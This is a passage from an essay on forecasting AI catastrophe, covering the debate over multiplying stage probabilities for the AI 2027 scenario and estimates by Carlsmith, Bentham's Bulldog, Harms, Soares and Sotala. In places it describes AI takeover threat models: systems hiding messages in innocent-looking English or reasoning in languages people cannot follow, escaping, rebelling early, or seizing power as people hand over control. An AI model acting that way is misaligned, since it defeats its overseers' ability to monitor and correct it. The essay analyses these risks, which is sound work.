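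The conjunction rule supports a more modest version of this argument without any multiplication. If one step has a 5% chance, the whole story has at most a 5% chance. The authors would probably not object, since they gave one of the story's details a 10% or 20% chance. How far the story's probability falls below 5% depends on how the steps are related.

### Steps that make later steps likelier

If the steps are independent, learning that Agent-1 had arrived on time would not change Agent-2's 5% chance. That is hard to believe, because in the story Agent-1 does much of the work of building Agent-2. The spies, in turn, steal Agent-2 because it is so capable.

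The table applies the chain rule, keeping 5% for the first step and changing only the other seven.

| Probability of each later step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5%, as Marcus assumed | 4 in 100 billion |
| 60% | 0.14% |
| 75% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

Replacing 5% with 60% makes the story about 36 million times as probable. Marcus could reply that 60% is far too high, and that even after Agent-1 the remaining steps would be longshots. If each of those has a 20% chance, the probability of the whole story is about 6 in 10 million. But he would then have to argue for each step's probability separately, with evidence on spies, training methods and governments.

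The steps can also depend on each other even if each really has a 5% chance by itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems will soon become good at AI research, and that each of the eight steps has a 90% chance if they do and about a 0.5% chance if they don't. Each step then has a 5% chance overall, as Marcus supposed, but the chance of all eight is about 2.2%, because they all depend largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. Multiplying without considering such links is one form of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

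Whichever figure is right, it is the probability of the scenario as written, not of catastrophe, which could also happen in other ways. *AI 2027* suggests that if neuralese doesn't arrive, AI systems might learn to reason in artificial languages that people can't follow, or to hide messages in innocent-looking English. It adds that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, the story would be importantly different and more hopeful. Catastrophe therefore doesn't require neuralese, though it would be good news if neuralese didn't arrive.

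The biological weapon is a similar case. Lifland told AXRP that the team considered the end of humanity overdetermined (bound to happen one way or another) once AI systems with the wrong aims were running everything. That view needs its own defence, and neither the conjunction rule nor Marcus's multiplication is relevant to it.

The same method would make the slowdown ending almost impossible. That ending shares the story's first steps and then needs several more, including a safer design that works within a few months and a deal between the United States and China. Lifland agreed that people in it get luckier than they should. Anyone who dismissed the route to extinction because of the 4 in 100 billion figure would have to dismiss this route to safety on similar grounds.

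Marcus did not rule out catastrophe. He highly doubted that AI would match human intelligence within three years, but he wouldn't promise that it would take more than ten, and he thought society was badly unprepared. He went beyond his arithmetic when he wrote that the scenario "almost certainly" underestimates the time left to prepare, "by years if not decades". If a story needs eight things to happen on schedule, a delay is very likely, but multiplying the probabilities doesn't show how long the delay will be.

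### Steps that are late and steps that never happen

Marcus's account of a missed step fits poorly with his calculation. He wrote that if excellent AI research agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) don't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after that "gets moved back". He later wrote that the entire scenario falls apart if any single step fails to happen. A late step changes the story's dates, while a step that never happens may change how it ends.

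The difference can be enormous. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of happening by its stated date but an 80% chance of happening eventually, once the earlier ones have. With the dates, and with Marcus's assumption of independence, the story has a probability of 4 in 100 billion. Without them it has

0.8⁸ = 17%

Somebody could therefore think the schedule absurd and still give the general course of events about one chance in six.

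Marcus seems to have doubted both when some steps would happen and whether others would happen at all. He expected reliable agents to take years of demonstrations and debugging, so his doubt about them was mostly about timing. But he thought AI systems might never acquire drives of their own, and without those the race ending would never happen. A calculation that separated these doubts would need two numbers for each step, one for its date and one for whether it happens at all.

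### Whether vividness does the persuading

Marcus also claimed that AI 2027 persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He cited the Linda problem and said that people love vivid scenarios but judge their probabilities badly. His examples were polished graphs, scenes with a worried president where he wanted an explanation of how Agent-3 works, and language that starts out neutral and becomes emotional.

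Marcus's claim about the story's effect on readers needs psychological evidence. The forecasts about Poland lend it some support, though they had nothing to do with AI. Lifland partly agrees with the claim, and told AXRP that one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. But a danger can feel more pressing without seeming more probable, and Marcus gave no evidence that any reader thought the story more probable than the outcome it entails.

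A reader may also have had better reasons for being persuaded, such as learning about a route to catastrophe or studying the research supplements. Marcus praised the supplement on superhuman programming as thoughtful. He noticed that only one of its three forecasts gave at least a 50% chance of such programming by 2027, and took this as a sign that AI 2027's own data didn't support its main text. We'd expect such low figures from a story set in the most likely year rather than the median year.

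### A story without accidents

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more sympathetic criticism in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Like the AI 2027 team, he expects that AI will probably kill everyone, and his most likely date for losing control was only about a year later than theirs. But he found the scenario "unrealistically smooth". The team had built it by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next, and Harms thought this led to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take by leaving out what might go wrong. Wars, terrorist attacks, tariffs and criminal CEOs are each unlikely in a given month, but over several years some of them will happen. Such events can slow AI down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up.

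Lifland described the same problem with an example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any month is that it won't happen. Over 30 months, however, the chance of no such event is

0.97³⁰ = 40%

so at least one will probably occur. A storyteller who adds one in a particular month, say the 14th, and none in any other gets a story with a probability of only 1.2%. The smooth story is over 30 times as probable as this one, and still more likely than not to be wrong about there being no such events.

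A die with four green faces and two red ones, like the one Tversky and Kahneman used, behaves the same way. The most probable single sequence of 20 rolls is 20 greens, with a chance of about 0.03%, but the expected number of greens is around 13. A forecaster can aim for the most probable story or for a typical one, and with enough steps the two will differ. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but he knew that each would give critics another improbable detail to attack.

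Harms predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because something unlikely would happen that it left out. He also objected to giving one company a lead of three months or more, since ideas spread when researchers change jobs and talk at parties.

### How the details fared

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the other predictions were on pace.

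| Detail | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual rate of revenue at the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

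Harms was right about the lead. AI 2027 did worst on the software test. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written, and AI 2027 forecast a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project also accepted that companies were keeping new models to themselves for less time than in the story.

The 65% depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first. They were also grading their own work, although they published the individual verdicts. Their score for how much AI was speeding up AI research was unexpectedly low, at 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point. The speed-up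 had grown about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower level.

The authors then used the 65% to move the dates back. In the scenario, the rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the climb would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They assumed that a late step delays the steps after it, as Marcus did when he wrote that everything gets moved back.

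#### The research agents Marcus doubted

Marcus's clearest forecast was that reliable agents that truly advanced AI research were unlikely by the end of 2025. Events supported him. The AI 2027 team itself judged that AI was helping a great deal with programming but less with other parts of AI research. In a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, open-source programmers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In an Anthropic survey, by contrast, the company's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their programming speed. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that agents had not turned out to be reliable, and predicted that AI would not reach general intelligence in 2026 or 2027.

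The delay on this step turned out to be short. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The length of programming task that AI could complete was also doubling faster than the project had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applied that description to Claude Code but credited its success partly to older, rule-based methods built into it. By then researchers were finding the speed-up difficult to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers were running agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure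 based on time per task.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the actual pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. They also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but this did not appear to have happened.

By November AI was doing original research. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that AI was speeding up research and that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Marcus was right that the end of 2025 was too early for agents that advance research. But this longshot arrived within about a year of its date, so it gives little support to his suggestion that the schedule was wrong by years or decades.

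### When an improbable story's details come true

A specific story starts with a low probability, but that probability can rise quickly if events match the story, because it makes definite predictions while vaguer rivals allow for almost anything. Under Bayes' rule, each possibility's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of what actually happened if that possibility were true, scaled so that the results add up to 100%.

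The example below uses invented numbers and three possibilities that exclude one another. In April 2025 a reader gives 2% to events following the general course of the story, 18% to equally fast progress by some other route, and 80% to slow progress. The story makes four predictions that the reader can check by the end of 2026. Each has a 90% chance of coming true if events are following the story, 50% if progress is fast by another route, and 30% if it is slow, whatever happened to the earlier predictions. If all four come true, the products are:

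- **The story's course:** 2% × 0.9⁴ = 1.312%
- **Another fast route:** 18% × 0.5⁴ = 1.125%
- **Slow progress:** 80% × 0.3⁴ = 0.648%

They add up to 3.085%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column of the table.

| Possibility | April 2025 | Three predictions right, one wrong | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's course | 2% | 5% | 43% |
| Another fast route | 18% | 40% | 36% |
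| Slow progress | 80% | 54% | 21% |

Slow progress is 40 times as probable as the story at the start, but after four correct predictions the story is twice as probable as slow progress. The conjunction rule still holds, because fast progress by any route rises from 20% to 79% and is always more probable than the story. A single wrong prediction would leave the story at 5% instead of 43%.

A correct prediction makes much difference only if rival forecasts would have got it wrong. Some of the correct details in *AI 2027* were easy, as its authors said about a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, which was already true at publication. The revenue figure is better evidence. AI Futures Project reports that participants in a separate forecasting survey underestimated the AI companies' total revenue for 2025 by a factor of about two, while the scenario's figure for the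 leading company was only slightly too low.

The exact story is already false, because it is a conjunction and one of its predicted test scores was wrong. Its authors now defend a looser claim, that events are following the same course more slowly. That claim was more probable from the start, but each success is weaker evidence for it because it would have fitted a wider range of results. A story that can run at any speed is very hard to refute by pointing to a missed date, so the fair procedure is to decide in advance how large a delay would count against it.

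In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Astral Codex Ten praises as almost entirely right, though it misdated some events and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. That record is a good reason to take AI 2027 more seriously. But readers noticed the 2021 forecast because it had done well, and if hundreds of people had published such forecasts, a few would have looked impressive by luck.

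Most of the successes also come from the part of the story that its critics found easiest to accept. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of steady improvement until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. If people who expect no leap would have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, the success of those predictions is only weak evidence for the story over their view. Replying to a similar point in the newsletter's article, Lifland said that evidence for or against a leap should appear beforehand, though people would have to look for it carefully. The speed-up in AI research is one place to look, because it produces the leap in the story.

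## Estimates made by multiplying stages

Other writers have multiplied stages more carefully than Marcus did, to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe itself. They name the stages and judge how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones have happened, as the chain rule requires. Two such estimates came to 2.6% and about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks this method tends to give answers that are much too low.

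### Five stages and six premises

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave a much lower estimate of the risk. He listed five things that could save humanity and judged each one assuming the earlier ones had failed. Harms, the MIRI researcher who found the AI 2027 story too smooth, wrote a long reply that restated the stages in words the blogger accepted.

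| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI systems that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the systems safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers invent better safety methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| The systems do something alarming, and people shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

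The full calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%. The blogger called a risk of that size insane and wanted the world to do far more about it. The figure excludes catastrophes that people cause deliberately using AI, which he thought more likely, at about 8%.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built his estimate from six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

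| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
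| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises, but fairly small increases would be enough. Raising each 65% to 74%, the 80% to 91% and each 40% to 46% brings the product to 10%. He had warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

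### Six coin flips for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky criticized the forecast in 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

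Yudkowsky had been calling this kind of reasoning the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people use it while warning against the conjunction fallacy. He renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying badly chosen probabilities.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that Silver's 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. He objected to the 50% Silver gave each of the last two stages, which he thought should have been more like 90% and 80%. Using the markets' 74% for those two stages together and keeping 50% for each of the other four raises Silver's total from 1.6% to 4.6%. This comparison is still a little unfair to Silver, because the markets knew how Trump had won the early contests and how his rivals were doing, while Silver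 could only suppose that Trump had somehow got through.

Yudkowsky explains the errors in these estimates with both logic and psychology. Two of the mistakes he describes break the rules of probability: estimating a stage's probability without assuming the earlier stages happened, and forgetting that an event can happen without passing through every stage. Anybody can check a calculation for these. He also claims that people who do assume the earlier stages don't adjust their estimates enough, that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, and that someone who wants to doubt an event will list more stages. These claims need evidence about how people make such estimates.

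### Mistakes that logic can find

A simple model shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than most commentators thought, with a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise he was a weak candidate with a 40% chance at each. The chance that he passes any one stage, considered alone, is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%

which is Silver's number. But the chance that he passes all six is

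0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

or seven times what Silver's multiplication gives. Each success makes it more likely that Trump is the strong candidate. After four successes that probability has risen from 20% to 86%, and the chance that he passes both remaining stages is 72%. The numbers are invented, but anyone with beliefs like these who multiplied six 50%s would be contradicting themselves.

Carlsmith and the blogger both estimated the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones had gone badly, so neither made this mistake in its simplest form.

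Multiplying stages gives the probability that all the stages happen, which can be lower than the probability of the outcome because other routes could also lead to it. Carlsmith therefore describes his result as a lower bound. Scientists might, for example, build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Any catastrophe in which AI systems seize power from humanity involves humanity losing power, so the fifth premise excludes no relevant scenarios. Such a catastrophe could most easily happen if the premise about incentives or the one about the difficulty of building safe systems were false. Someone who thinks the 5% estimate leaves out a lot should therefore be able to describe a likely catastrophe in which one of those two premises is false.

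### Whether people's numbers drift towards the middle

Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and somebody splits it into ten stages. The ten conditional probabilities must then average about 93%. A person who never goes above 80%, for fear of sounding overconfident, will get at most

0.8¹⁰ = 11%

and with twenty stages at most 1.2%. The arithmetic is certain, but how often people hold back like this is a question for experiments.

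Some indirect support comes from the model by Costello and Watts, in which faulty memory pulls people's estimates towards 50%. If people misremember one episode in ten, they give a stage with a true probability of 95% an average estimate of 86%. Six such stages have a 74% chance of all happening, but the estimates multiply to 40%. The model predicts the opposite error for unlikely stages. A true 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, so the estimated chance of eight such independent stages all happening would be thousands of times too high. The pull towards 50% therefore lowers the multiplied estimate only when most of the stages are likely.

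In a more direct test, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) to judge the six premises in Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the results. The forecasters rated the first three premises higher than he had, with medians of 80%, 90% and 58%, and the last three much lower, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Those six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for all six premises being true was 1%, about five times as high.

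Yudkowsky would expect this gap, but there are at least two other explanations for it. One is that multiplying medians can give a number that few or no forecasters believe. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 80% and 10%, another gives 10% and 80%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But two of the three people have a product of 8%, so the median of their own products is 8%, and the gap appears without anyone making a mistake.

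The other explanation is that people tend to rate a conjunction as more probable than the product of its parts, as Tversky and Kahneman reported. So if somebody's direct estimate is 1% and their stages multiply to 0.2%, you can't tell from the gap alone whether their stage estimates are too low or their direct estimate is too high.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a separate question that did not use the six premises. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These estimates imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, twelve times the product of the six medians. The later deadline could explain much of this difference, since it allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen.

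Kokotajlo's estimates are a clearer case because all the numbers are his own. In a review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, gave the premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44%. But he put the overall risk by 2070 at 65%, and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. Some of this gap may come from catastrophes that don't fit the premises, so it isn't a measure of bias either.

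However, in a survey of 42 people, mostly readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, respondents' overall estimates of the risk were roughly the same as the products of their estimates for the separate stages. This suggests that splitting the question didn't distort their views, unless they calculated their overall estimates from the stages.

None of these results shows whether the higher or the lower estimates are closer to the truth. Forecasting skill doesn't settle the question, because superforecasters have done badly on AI before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did much better than expected on three standard tests. Superforecasters had given the actual scores probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts on the subject had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. These were forecasts of single test scores, so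 people can underestimate AI progress without multiplying any stages.

Forecasting tournaments could properly test Yudkowsky's psychological claims by randomly assigning some forecasters to estimate an event's probability directly and others to estimate it in stages, for hundreds of events that resolve within a year. If events that the second group put at 5% happened 15% of the time, while the first group's estimates were accurate, splitting events into stages would have caused the underestimates.

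### Harms on the five stages

The blogger defended his numbers partly by taking what he called "the outside view on each step", which left him unsure about many of them. By this he meant relying on general caution about uncertain claims instead of a detailed picture of each situation. Harms replied with an example in which the same habit makes catastrophe look likely. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who has no particular view about 2093 might say that 99% sounds reasonable for that year. A hundred such answers give

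0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

for survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

The multiplication is correct for anyone who expects a 1% risk every year. But by 2093 people would have lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years, and someone who pictured this would probably put that year's risk much lower. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total for the century would be about 10%. Splitting a safe future into stages can therefore lead people to overestimate the danger, just as splitting a catastrophe into stages can lead them to underestimate it.

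Harms also accuses the blogger of counting some reasons for optimism twice. The 70% for better safety methods applies only if ordinary training has failed to make AI systems safe. But the blogger based that 70% partly on shaping the systems' drives by rewarding good behaviour and on training them in many environments, which are both parts of ordinary training. Harms considers it more natural to merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

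Whether this is a mistake depends on why ordinary training failed. If it failed because one company was careless, better methods might still work well. If it failed because AI systems learned to look safe without being safe, many of the better methods would probably fail too. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40% would double the final estimate, from 2.6% to 5.2%.

Similar reasoning applies to the last stage. The blogger doubted that AI systems could kill everyone partly because they might need to run experiments that they couldn't hide. Harms points out that this stage already assumes that nobody has caught the systems or shut them down. The blogger stated this condition correctly but didn't picture a world that meets it, where people may trust the systems, and the systems may have money, helpers and laboratories.

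Harms objects that the 60% chance of a shutdown depends on several things all happening. An AI system has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. The blogger himself had remarked that five events with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. They would need to average 90% to reach 60%. Using one in three for this stage raises the blogger's total to 4.4%.

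But this argument also multiplies stages, so it needs the same care. People frightened enough to unite and defeat an AI system would be much more likely than usual to support a ban. Harms's list is a good reason to ask what the 60% estimate assumes, but the estimate of 80% for each item is no better supported.

Harms adds that the five stages leave out some dangers, such as a single hostile system among many safe ones, or people gradually losing influence to AI without any takeover. He would prefer only two stages, that people might not build superintelligence and that it might turn out fine if they do. He would count the warning and shutdown as a way of not building it, because the book's claim is about what happens if somebody does.

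The grouping matters more than it seems to. On the blogger's numbers, the risk if people build such systems is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.9%

which is below the 5% that Harms considers the least an informed person could reasonably believe. If a shutdown were impossible, the blogger's other numbers would put the risk at 7.2%, which is above it. So part of their disagreement is about which question the number should answer.

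### In defence of stages

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and had answered it in advance. He said he was explicitly assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people can also go wrong by not multiplying the probabilities of the many things an argument requires. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who had won the early stages would very probably win the rest, while an AI system that nobody had managed to make safe might still fail to defeat humanity. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger avoided the most obvious errors, but he says intending to condition on earlier stages doesn't guarantee doing it well.

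Carlsmith listed the same dangers in his report before giving his numbers. He worried that he might not imagine the earlier premises vividly enough, that a reluctance to use very high probabilities would make every extra premise lower the final estimate, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. But he argued that breaking a claim into very few premises, or forecasting it directly, can hide how many conditions it depends on. A possible bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better.

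Carlsmith tested his answer by restating the argument with three premises. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the systems, a 35% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he had grown used to the six premises. Comparing estimates from two people who had never seen each other's numbers would be a better check.

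Yudkowsky directed his harshest criticism at the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed nothing had gone wrong at earlier stages. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the others. He also denied that he wanted to be sceptical. He would have loved cryonics to work, and two friends had mostly convinced him that it might, but estimating the stages made him much more doubtful. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

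One reader who commented on the exchange thought Kaufman had probably still adjusted his estimates too little. By his numbers, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would make most of the later problems less likely too. Making such adjustments for about thirty stages is very hard, which is a good reason to use fewer. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used stages all the time. This is only one person's memory, but those forecasters' predictions had been checked against events.

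The argument is partly about whether "fallacy" refers to multiplying stages or to the mistakes people make while doing it. The chain rule guarantees the right answer if the stages and their probabilities are right, so only the mistakes should be called a fallacy. Someone who says an estimate contains the fallacy should therefore be able to name the stage whose probability is too low or the missing route, as Harms did.

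### Uncertainty about the stages

A person who avoids all these mistakes will still be unsure of the numbers. Suppose that a catastrophe needs two stages, and that the probability of each is either 10% or 90%. The two possibilities are equally likely, and learning the probability of one stage says nothing about the other. There are then four equally likely cases:

| First stage | Second stage | Both stages |
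|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The mean of the last column is 25%, the same as if each stage had a known probability of 50%. But the median is only 9%, because a single low number makes the product low even if the others are high. The gap between the median and the mean grows with more stages.

"Dissolving AI Risk", an essay written for a contest on AI forecasting, applied this idea to Carlsmith's premises. It used the survey of 42 people, whose questions were adapted from those premises. A computer built 5,000 sets of answers by choosing one respondent's answer to each question at random, then multiplied the answers in each set. In about half of the sets, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was below 3%. The essay's best estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results, which gives very low values far more influence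 than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean was 9.6%.

For decisions about a single catastrophe, the ordinary mean is the right number to use. In the two-stage example, consider a ticket that pays $10 if both stages happen. Its average value over the four equally likely cases is $2.50, so someone who sold it for 90 cents because the median was 9% would expect to lose $1.60. Not knowing which case is real is no reason to put the chance of catastrophe below 25%. The median is still useful for other purposes. If inexpensive research could show whether a stage's probability was 10% or 90%, it might save a government from spending heavily on a danger that turned out to be small.

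Mixing people's answers at random leaves the mean unchanged only if their answers for different stages are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to each of six stages and another gives 95% to each. Their totals are close to 0% and 74%, which average 37%. Mixing their answers at random, as in the essay, lowers the mean to 3.6%, because most mixtures include some of the 20% answers. In the survey the effect was smaller but still large. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together instead of mixing them raised the mean from 9.6% to 17.3%.

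## Many routes to catastrophe and many routes to safety

People who think that multiplying the probabilities of a story's stages makes an AI catastrophe look too improbable often argue that there are other routes to it. Kaj Sotala made this argument at length in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a book chapter on the many ways AI could go wrong, "any one of which could lead to disaster".

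### Sotala's table and Soares's list

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala describes the usual story. A research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and it becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that such stories have "lots of burdensome details", and adds that focusing on one story makes people miss the others. He therefore divides the story into five questions and lists several answers to each.

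| Question | The usual story | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| How large an advantage does the AI gain? | Enough to dominate the world | Enough to kill ten million people |
| When does it turn against people? | When it can take over the world | Earlier, even with a poor chance of success |
| Where does its power come from? | It improves itself until it is superintelligent | Skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulation; people gradually handing over control |
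| How does it get free? | It escapes | Its owners release it for profit; it stays confined, but nobody dares to ignore its advice |
| How many AIs are there? | One | Several |

Different combinations of answers produce different stories. In one, several fairly weak AI systems rebel early because each expects a rival to move first if it waits. In another, companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI until they can't manage without it.

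Leaving out timing, Sotala's full table allows 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations. The count doesn't measure how likely catastrophe is, since listing a third way for an AI to escape would raise it to 360 without making the world more dangerous. Each combination is also about as detailed as the story he started with.

Sotala strengthens his case more when he drops the usual story's requirement that the AI be superintelligent. He points out that an AI could be dangerous with only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, such as skill at manipulating people. Every superintelligence that could take over has those capabilities, so by the conjunction rule his version is at least as probable as the usual one. Counting disasters that kill ten million people also raises the probability, but because it includes more outcomes, the resulting figure is not comparable with an estimate of extinction risk.

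Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made a bolder argument in 2022. He put the chance of AGI causing ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, and people thought he was predicting a long and unlikely chain of disasters. He replied that survival requires a long and unlikely chain of successes. In his view, somebody must have a workable plan for using AGI safely and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem, and the organization that builds AGI must tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

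Soares describes few particular routes to catastrophe, but in his argument every requirement that people fail to meet is a route. If survival needs A, B and C, catastrophe happens when at least one of them fails. A long list of requirements therefore makes survival look unlikely, just as a long list of details makes a catastrophe story look unlikely.

He anticipated the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepted that the requirements depend on each other, mainly through how competent humanity is, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity will handle AGI competently, in which case it meets each of three requirements with a probability of 90%. Otherwise, the probability for each is 20%. Each requirement then has a 41% chance overall, and multiplying three of these gives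 a 93% risk of ruin. The correct figure is

1 − (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) = 78%

Soares thinks competence is unlikely, citing the US government's response to COVID, including its ban on private testing. His figure of more than 90% therefore depends mostly on this judgment about people, not on the number of requirements. A reader also objected that Soares had not listed the assumption that an AI that turned against humanity would win. If it might lose, people could survive without meeting every requirement.

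### How researchers divide the probability

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers which routes they considered most likely in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which they ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave probabilities for what had happened:

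- **Superintelligence.** A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they eventually cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity loses some of its influence over the future.
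- **War.** Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- **Misuse.** People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.
- **Other scenarios.**

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely: 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, but each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

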